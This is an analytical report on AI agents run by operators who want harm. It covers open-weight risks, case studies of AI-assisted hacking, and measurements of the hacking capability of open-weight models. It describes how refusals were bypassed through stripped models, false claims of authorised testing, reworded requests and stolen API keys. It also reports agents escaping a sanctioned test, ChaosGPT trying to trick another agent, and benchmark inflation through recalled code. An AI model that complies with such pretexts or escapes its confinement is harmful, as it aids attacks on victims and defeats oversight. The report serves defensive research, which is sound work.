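# Defending against AI agents whose operators want them to do harm

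## What changes when the person running an AI agent wants it to do harm?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and run in a loop so that it can take many steps without being instructed at each one. Its operator is the person or group that runs it, chooses its goals and controls the machines it runs on. Much of the research on AI safety assumes the operator means well and examines how the agent might still go wrong. But some operators want the agent to break into computers, defraud people or do something worse, and they will rewrite its instructions or retrain the underlying model to make it do so. Defending against them means finding the safety techniques that still work when the operator is trying to defeat them.

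### How developers make and release models

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, the developer (the organisation that trains the model) feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

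Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change how it behaves. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again on examples of complying with those requests, for a small fraction of what the first stage cost.

So it matters a great deal who holds a model's weights. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed provider controls, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says open-weight models have real advantages. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not changing unless they change it, and some safety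 research requires access to the weights.

The drawback is that an open-weight release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

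### Three routes to a harmful agent

An agent can do harm because it goes wrong despite its operator's wishes, because an outsider hijacks it, or because its operator wants the harm.

Agents go wrong by themselves when training teaches them something other than what the trainer meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody wanted this failure, and any operator would help fix it.

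Hijacking also makes the operator a victim. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out in its operator's name. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the January 2025 edition, reports from developers' own figures that attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time. An operator facing this risk has good reason to install filters and read the logs.

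An operator who wants an AI agent to do harm has no reason to stop it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, classes this as misuse, where the user is the adversary, and treats it separately from misalignment, where the AI is the adversary. Against misuse, it proposes training the model to refuse, watching for attempts to get at dangerous capabilities, restricting the riskiest models to vetted users, and guarding the weights against theft. That is a sensible plan for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. But all four measures depend on the developer, and only the refusal training leaves any trace in a model once its weights are public.

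Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, while the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts any organisation that adapts a model as a developer. If both definitions are used, a criminal organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model for fraud is a developer of that model. An agent that then commits fraud is doing what this developer intended, so the fraud counts as neither misuse nor misalignment.

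### Aligned with whom?

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which the fraudster's agent has, from social alignment, which it lacks. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals fit the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

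In their own, milder example, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. He tolerates the damage as a side effect, whereas a harmful operator wants the damage itself, or money that can only be made by causing it. In both cases the system harms other people while doing the job it was built for.

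Techniques that make an agent follow its operator's intentions more faithfully also make it more useful to an operator who intends harm. Korinek and Balwit treat direct alignment as largely a matter of better implementation, and social alignment as a matter of governance. In social alignment, the operator's interests conflict with the group's, so someone outside has to enforce norms on the operator.

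Harmful operators can run two kinds of agent. The first is an obedient agent used for a harmful purpose. It has no aim beyond its current task, and would book flights as readily as it scans a network for weaknesses. Without its operator, it eventually runs out of instructions. The second is an agent to which the operator gives a destructive goal of its own, by prompt or by fine-tuning. At launch, this agent also matches its operator's wishes, but that may change if the operator has a change of heart or goes to prison while the agent keeps running.

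An operator who fine-tunes an agent for one harm may also get others that nobody chose, possibly including harm to the operator. The agent would then have lost direct alignment too. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

Nobody knows how many people would release such an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several possible motives: malice, the belief that humans should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems, which might lead some people to remove restrictions for reasons they consider ethical. The report notes significant uncertainty about how common these motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems to that end.

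In an early attempt that was close to a joke, someone in April 2023 took Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT models in a loop with web search and file storage, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The agent, called ChaosGPT, ran in a "continuous" mode and was set to keep going until it succeeded. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and tried to enlist a second agent to do more research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and ChaosGPT tried and failed to trick it into ignoring its programming. ChaosGPT posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers and had no other effect on the world.

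### What each operator still runs into

ChaosGPT's operator only wrote prompts. An operator who does only that on a closed model faces the most obstacles. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that flag harmful inputs and outputs. The developer can monitor accounts for signs of abuse, verify customers' identities before serving them (know-your-customer checks), ban a customer, or withdraw a model altogether. These barriers sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced test that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models' safeguards. Still, an attack on a closed model passes through a service that the developer or its licensed provider controls, where someone may notice it, fix the vulnerability and close the account.

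Other operators use an open-weight model through a company that rents out access to a hosted copy. The host is then in roughly the same position as the developer of a closed model, and can log, filter and ban if it chooses to. AISI writes that such measures "cannot be universally applied" once weights are public. A careful host can apply them to its own customers, but those customers can move to a less careful host or download the model themselves. The refusal training does stay with the model on any host, as long as nobody alters the weights.

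An operator who downloads a model's weights, modifies them and runs them privately escapes nearly all of these safeguards. No company sees the prompts, and there is no account to close. Casper and colleagues think it is well worth developers releasing filters with an open-weight model, but they also say that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable the filters. AISI considers refusal training often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Its testers hardly needed to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, which only occasionally refused the hacking tasks they set. They got past those refusals with little trouble.

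The operator may not have to retrain a model, either. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Sellers and users call these models "abliterated" or "uncensored". Their quality can be lower. In *BOSSAI*, security company Acronis' investigation of a lone attacker, commercial models and unmodified open ones refused to hack. The attacker then ran uncensored models locally, but they worked less well.

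A thief who stole the weights of a closed model would have the same freedom, usually with a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

### Whose cooperation each technique needs

Whether a familiar safety technique still works depends on whose cooperation it needs. The last column of the table assumes the hardest case, in which the operator wants harm and runs the model's weights privately.

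| Technique | Who has to cooperate | Against a harmful operator with private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, including ordinary refusal training | The developer, who trains the model, and the operator, who must leave the result alone | Fails once the operator retrains the model or downloads a stripped copy |
| Operator-side monitoring: logs, filters, human approval of the agent's plans | The operator | Fails at once |
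| Usage policies | The operator, or a provider able to see violations | Fails at once, because no provider is watching |
| Account bans | The developer or host | Fails at once, because there is no account |
| Off switches | Whoever controls the machines | Fails if the operator owns them; a landlord could still cut off rented ones |
| Safeguards in the weights, built to survive retraining | The developer, before release | Open to test |
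| Outside detection | Targets, network companies, hosts and police | Open to test |

Much of the recent work on agents is monitoring by the operator. For example, some developers now make users confirm an agent's plan before it acts. This is a good precaution against an agent that misreads its instructions, but a user who wants the agent to carry out a break-in will simply confirm the plan.

The table also shows a problem with a principle developers rely on heavily. Because every safeguard has holes, they stack several, expecting that one will probably stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues order the layers as training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and the resilience of society. The arithmetic behind stacking holds only if the layers fail more or less independently. If three filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets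 through all three. An operator who moves the model to a private machine removes all three filters at once, along with the logs and the bans.

Training and society's resilience are then the layers that can still help. Developers can try to build in tamper resistance, which means safeguards designed to survive deliberate changes to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any such safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removing it laborious. Developers can also use data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. They have to take either measure before release, because they can't fix the model afterwards.

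Making safeguards harder to remove could still help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, and the concern is about highly motivated people. This is less reassuring when others have already removed the safeguards and put the altered models online. Measures that protect the targets do not depend on the operator's skill in altering models. Shah and colleagues include one such measure in their plan, which is to use AI to patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly. Once a vulnerability is patched, no agent can exploit it, whatever its operator has done to the weights.

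## What have operators of harmful agents done so far?

Nearly all the harmful operators on record are hackers. Some wanted money, some seem to work for a government, and investigators can only guess at the motives of a few. The break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face earlier in 2026 is a different kind of case. According to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, OpenAI did not intend the attack, and its agents had escaped from a sanctioned test.

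### BOSSAI: a lone operator with private models

In autumn 2026 researchers at Acronis came across a hacker's attack platform on a server that looked like a badly configured development machine. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, his hacking tools and his victims' data. The researchers are highly confident that the operator is a single person based in Hualien City, Taiwan.

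*Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents, some active and some idle, with jobs such as managing infrastructure, scanning, breaking in and writing reports. The operator aimed them at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis lists emergency services, banks, universities, military systems, phone directories, online shops and gambling sites as targets. It could find no aim beyond getting into as many of them as possible, presumably for money.

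Most of these attacks failed. The Hacker News reports that the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. The worst confirmed loss was a set of emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, with the time, type and street-level location of each incident. In Thailand, the agents identified 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. They also got into a fire-dispatch technology supplier's database, which still had its default password. They had no confirmed break-ins at four other targets tied to Taiwan's emergency services, and in one of those attempts a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

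The operator would have preferred better models. He used commercial ones to build his infrastructure, but Acronis found that they resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a vulnerability. Several required proof that the work was legal and refused when he didn't provide it. Unmodified Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their refusals included lectures on the law.

Models stripped of their safeguards and running on the operator's own hardware did nearly all the attacking. They were short of computing resources and made things up, especially when they had a lot of data to handle. They also produced more output than one person could keep up with.

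Removing the safeguards may not have been what made the models weak. In November 2026 an intruder secretly replaced a DeepSeek model that Prime Intellect was hosting for customers with a safeguard-stripped copy, which stayed in place for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in later tests the copy refused almost nothing, while its scores on two capability benchmarks had not changed. BOSSAI's operator was probably held back more by having to use models small enough to run on his machines. If so, the refusals hindered him a lot because he was short of hardware, and they would hinder a richer operator less.

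The operator picked the targets, and the 12 agents did the scanning, break-ins and data collection. Acronis describes the agents as working together, but The Hacker News explains that they couldn't communicate with each other, so the operator copied and pasted text between them.

The operator had also told the agents not to bother him. Without his input, they skipped targets he might well have wanted, including a Honduran military base that they judged out of scope. This was not a safeguard, because nobody designed it and an agent that understood its operator better would have chosen differently.

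Taiwanese police may since have found him. According to 台灣大紀元's Chinese-language report *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026), Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced in mid-November that hackers had been using AI agents since April to obtain ambulance dispatch information, including calls about cardiac arrests, and had sold it to funeral businesses. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) connects the investigation to BOSSAI and mentions three suspects, two of them in detention. The connection is plausible but unconfirmed, and three suspects are hard to reconcile with Acronis' confident conclusion that the operator worked alone.

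### Spies on a closed model

The most extensive operation on a closed model used Anthropic's Claude and was run by a group the company calls GTG-20006. Anthropic suspects the group of spying for Russia, and the group's methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. The case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

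GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe: ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

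The group used AI at every stage. AI researched targets, built and ran the phishing operation, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents reworked the malware until it went undetected. The humans chose whom to spy on and then, Anthropic observed, stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions.

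Nothing in Anthropic's account of the group suggests that refusals slowed it down. Antivirus detections, which used to force spies into lengthy rebuilding, had also become easy to get around. Losing access to Claude did hurt the group, but by then it had already taken a great deal.

Even so, Anthropic saw more of this operation than any outsider did. It could read the group's plans as well as its attacks, so it could name types of target that the group had studied but not attacked. It also identified one operator's handle and language. It then disrupted the activity, changed its safeguards in response, and passed intelligence to authorities and other companies. In a separate case involving criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, it also banned accounts and worked with victims to repair the damage.

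Nobody could have done these things to BOSSAI's agents while they ran on stripped models. A target's first possible warning was the attack itself. Acronis learned at least as much about BOSSAI as Anthropic did about GTG-20006, but only because the operator had left his server exposed. The Hacker News points out that Acronis didn't say in its report whether the victims or the Taiwanese authorities were told.

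A provider can also keep its best models away from people it doesn't trust. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that hadn't been released yet, and all of them failed. This is one of the few safeguards in the record that withstood repeated attacks by an operator.

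Bans are less effective when the operator uses someone else's account. Software connects to a closed model with an API key, a kind of password that the provider also uses for billing. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 ran his campaign on stolen keys for a month, blending his requests into the traffic of the keys' real owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates similarly used a victim's keys that they found during a break-in. The provider still sees all the requests, but it has to work out which ones come from the thief, and disabling the key also cuts off the victim.

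### An amateur on a stolen account

Refusals had even less effect on a hacker whose logs the malware research group OALABS analysed in June 2026. Its report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, covers more than 1,000 sessions with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code but also OpenAI's Codex. The logs document break-ins at no fewer than 14 companies.

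The hacker in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* did very little himself. He chose the targets, supplied a cover story, usually that he was doing authorised security testing, and gave instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified likely weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and gathered the data. It also wrote up each success with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth.

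Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. Most came when the hacker asked how to make money from the data, which the models often recognised as an odd request for a legitimate tester. He reworded his requests and eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling the data. The logs don't show that he made any money. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) adds that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed.

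One operator used a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer, and for a time both of them used it. The operator had installed it on a server he had also broken into. The server's owner noticed, saved the operator's files and gave them to OALABS. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, based on a résumé he had asked Claude to help with.

Refusals stopped BOSSAI's operator from using commercial models for his attacks but barely inconvenienced this man. His models' age may partly explain the difference. OALABS identifies them as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, at least a generation behind the best at the time, and accepts that this may have made them more likely to comply. The two men also behaved differently. BOSSAI's operator couldn't show that his work was legal, and Acronis says it is unclear what the models would have done if he had forged a letter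 of authorisation.

Cisco Talos studied logs that many hackers had left behind and found that, across models and platforms, an unsupported claim of permission was usually enough to get a model to help. But such claims are often true. Thousands of people attack computer systems for a living at the owners' request, and they ask for the same things in the same words as hackers do. The OALABS editor, who works in a related profession, opposes stricter refusals for that reason, and thinks a hacker could get similar results from less restrictive models such as Kimi, a Chinese family of open-weight models.

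### What a refusal costs

This suggests measuring a refusal by what the operator loses, which is the difference in quality between the model that refuses and the best one that won't, plus the trouble of switching. That loss was large for BOSSAI's operator and small for others.

A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos study built an agent to attack small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When one model refused to help, he spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. He guided the agent through the first few attempts and then let it run through a list of targets by itself. At one app it copied a database of more than 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal of funds. Talos rates the uncensored model's performance far higher than Acronis rates those in BOSSAI, so BOSSAI does not establish that uncensored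 models are bad at hacking. The Telegram apps also had serious security flaws, which made them easier to attack than most of BOSSAI's targets.

Enterprise DNA (2026), a business site, reports a similar case documented by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Attackers targeting more than 460 servers used DeepSeek after the safety controls on Claude and OpenAI's models had blocked them. Such attackers can easily find substitutes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on that site in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

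Refusals can also come too late. Another hacker in the Talos study, who knew little about programming, got a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model objected repeatedly once it became obvious that he was controlling other people's devices, apparently nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then the tool already worked. He still needed help to maintain the tool, and had to argue with the model over every repair. A more skilled operator could have maintained it alone.

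### A hundred agents against their own operator

None of these cases shows how well recent models without safeguards perform on adequate hardware. *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) reports a small test of this. One weekend in September, Shankar instructed about 100 agents to break into any of the author's own online accounts. The agents ran on recent open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed. They had five hours and little information beyond Shankar's name.

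The agents got into five accounts, three through security flaws in old side projects and demo apps that Shankar had built and left online, and two through weak passwords. An agent guessed one of these passwords because it closely resembled one that had already leaked. The agents also made 16 attempts at social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than software, and found several pieces of sensitive personal information.

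They did not get into the most important accounts (email, banking and a password manager) or find any previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They also claimed six software vulnerabilities, but only three had any real effect.

The test had only one target, who, unlike most people, had a trail of home-made web projects for the agents to search. Without those projects, the agents' five hours of work would have yielded only two accounts. The test also didn't compare the agents with a human attacker or ordinary hacking software. However, Shankar meant to imitate an attacker without much skill, and expects that someone who put in more effort would do substantially better.

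Shankar set the goal, provided the machines and used another model to help monitor the agents. The agents did the rest, including choosing what to attack and how.

An unmodified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had refused to take part, whereas DeepSeek V4-Pro seldom refused AISI's testers. GLM-5.3's refusal made little difference, because versions with the safeguards removed were available for free. But the agents never got past the security on the target's most important accounts. During their attempts, Shankar received more than a dozen emails about password resets, which would have warned a real victim that something was wrong.

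### Attacks where nobody can name the model

For some attacks, investigators can't tell whether a provider had a chance to intervene. In July 2026 hackers used agents against government bodies in Taiwan. The Israeli security company Dream found 1,395 of the hackers' files in an online archive. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that over four days the attack compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

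OpenClaw and Hermes, the programs that connected a model to its tools, are open-source, but either can work with a closed model. Headlines called the whole attack open-source, though Dream does not identify the model, as Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck points out in a quote in TechRadar. If the model was closed, its provider had the requests in its logs.

Up to eight agents worked at once, ranking routes into the systems and looking for alternatives when a route failed. They were more careful than BOSSAI's agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes how they threw out seven of their own false positives and accepted a finding only after six rounds of checking. The human operators' best-documented contribution was getting past the models' initial refusals by presenting the whole operation as authorised testing.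 Hogue-Spears notes that every confirmed way in was a familiar weakness, such as passwords based on employee numbers, so better security at the target would have hindered these operators more than the refusals did.

Investigators have even less evidence about a case from early July. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes an extortion attack on a company's database, which the security firm Sysdig reconstructed from the code the attacker sent. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Clark argues that an AI agent was in charge, because the code contained long explanations of its own purpose and the attacker diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds.

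The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered those records even by paying. The operator may not have been able to collect the money either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a real wallet, but it is also a standard example from software documentation, which the model may have reproduced from memory. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so it can't tell whether the operator supplied the address, which actions were the human's and which were the agent's, or whether any model refused along the way. A defender facing a competent operator with private weights should expect similar gaps in what they can learn.

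### How far to trust the record

These cases came to light in several ways. Anthropic found GTG-20006 among its own customers. BOSSAI's operator left his server exposed, the OALABS hacker used a server whose owner was watching it, and the hackers in the Taiwan government case left an archive online. The Talos logs also came from mistakes, one of the researchers told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). An operator who runs private weights on a properly secured machine would not be found in any of these ways, though the attack might still be noticed as an unexplained break-in.

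The record almost certainly undercounts private operations, though nobody knows by how much. The security research groups SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running open-weight models and reachable from the internet, according to a news digest, *2026-01-30 AI创业新闻* (2026). None had the monitoring that commercial platforms apply by default, so a harmful operation on one of them could go unrecorded. Most of the owners are presumably harmless, but the count leaves out machines whose owners had properly blocked access from the internet.

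Axios reports that hackers mostly use closed models, which would mean that providers can see most of what goes on. The Talos evidence can't establish this, because it comes from logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on a computer, and a search for those logs will mainly find people who use those programs. The finding may still be correct, since closed models are more capable and, as the OALABS hacker showed, not very hard to persuade.

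Careless operators are also more likely to appear in the record. One who asks his hacking agent to edit his résumé, for example, is easier to catch than one who doesn't, and is probably worse at other things too. The known cases may therefore make operators in general look clumsier than they are.

Published accounts, however, tend to overstate the severity of each case. Most come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and gain publicity from being the first to report one. Clark presents JADEPUFFER as the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. Within days, Expel, a rival security firm, responded with *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

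The summaries of these reports can also be more alarming than the details. Acronis wrote in its summary that medical data was stolen in confirmed breaches, but The Hacker News found that its detailed account describes the Taipei patient records only as exposed. Hogue-Spears noticed that Dream's summary describes the attackers installing backdoors, but in its step-by-step account, a login check stopped them.

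Victims have an incentive to play down attacks. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents in July. But CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident. That is hard to reconcile with 85 compromised accounts, unless "handled" means only that they cleaned up afterwards.

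Anthropic's report is embarrassing for the company because it describes serious crimes committed with its own product, but it also advertises the company's ability to catch them. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases it found rather than typical misuse, so they don't show how common such operations are. Outsiders can check little of the report. News stories such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) take the details of GTG-20006 from Anthropic, although Microsoft had separately described the group's hotel Wi-Fi method in July.

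Acronis's report on BOSSAI gives fairly strong evidence that refusals pushed one operator onto worse tools. Acronis devoted a good part of the report to the agents' failures, even though competent agents would have made a more frightening story, and the details that a source had no reason to invent deserve the most trust. But the evidence is about one man with limited hardware, and he still broke into about ten organisations.

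The operators in these cases used their agents for theft, spying, extortion or a political grudge. None seems to have given an agent destruction as a goal in itself, as ChaosGPT's operator did in 2023. This is only mildly encouraging, because the operators who have been caught mostly wanted data or money and had to attack other people's computers repeatedly to get it. If someone released a destructive agent from a private machine and it got no further than ChaosGPT, it would probably have left nothing to find.

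## How capable are the agents that such an operator can run?

An operator who wants an agent that no company can monitor has to build it on an open-weight model. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, which began in 2023, the best closed models have consistently beaten the best open-weight ones. Researchers therefore describe what such an operator can do as a lag, the number of months since the best closed model was about as good as the best open-weight model is now. Defenders have about that long to find and fix weaknesses with a new closed model before anyone can run an open-weight model of similar ability in private.

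Most careful measurements are of hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, so they are not evidence of how well an open-weight agent would commit fraud, for example.

### Short tasks and a long attack

In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with older closed ones. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually take a specialist with more than ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

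The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, which in this case imitates a company with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

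AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has less confidence in the range results, partly because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause matters because even an amateur operator can remind an agent of its plan, but helping it past a difficult step takes a skilled one.

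The open-weight models were also cheaper. One run on the range used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An operator could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help if the model fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. An operator who wants privacy also has to pay for suitable hardware, which may cost more than the advertised price suggests.

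### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 scored well below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on two of CAISI's tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to write the most powerful exploit it can, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns partial credit for lesser results, such as crashing the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7%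 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 in August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI runs its own version of the test, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 57.2% for Mythos Preview. But the improvement over the previous GLM model looks real, since Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

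Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% that ChinaTechNews gives for Anthropic's Mythos 5. A model that has practised one kind of task can do better on tests of that task than on a whole attack, so GLM-5.3's score may overstate what it can do.

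Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricting models like GLM-5.3, so it has some interest in making the model look dangerous. But it also had to admit that a free model had nearly matched one it had considered too risky for general release. In September, CAISI, which doesn't sell models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

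GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, based partly on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved between several machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do better, but it had seen closed models make similar progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

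Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, which helped it notice what had changed. In some of those runs, the recalled code only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. An agent would not have this help with a company's private software. Closed models also recall code this way, so recall probably inflates every model's score more than it distorts the lag between open and closed models.

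### How long the window stays open

The measurements don't agree on a single figure.

| Who measured | What they tested | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | 32-step simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
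| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | Building exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 5 months |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combines hacking tests into one index for the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 is 6-7 months behind on this index, a longer lag than Anthropic's comparison implies. For general capability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models are therefore further behind in hacking than in general capability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

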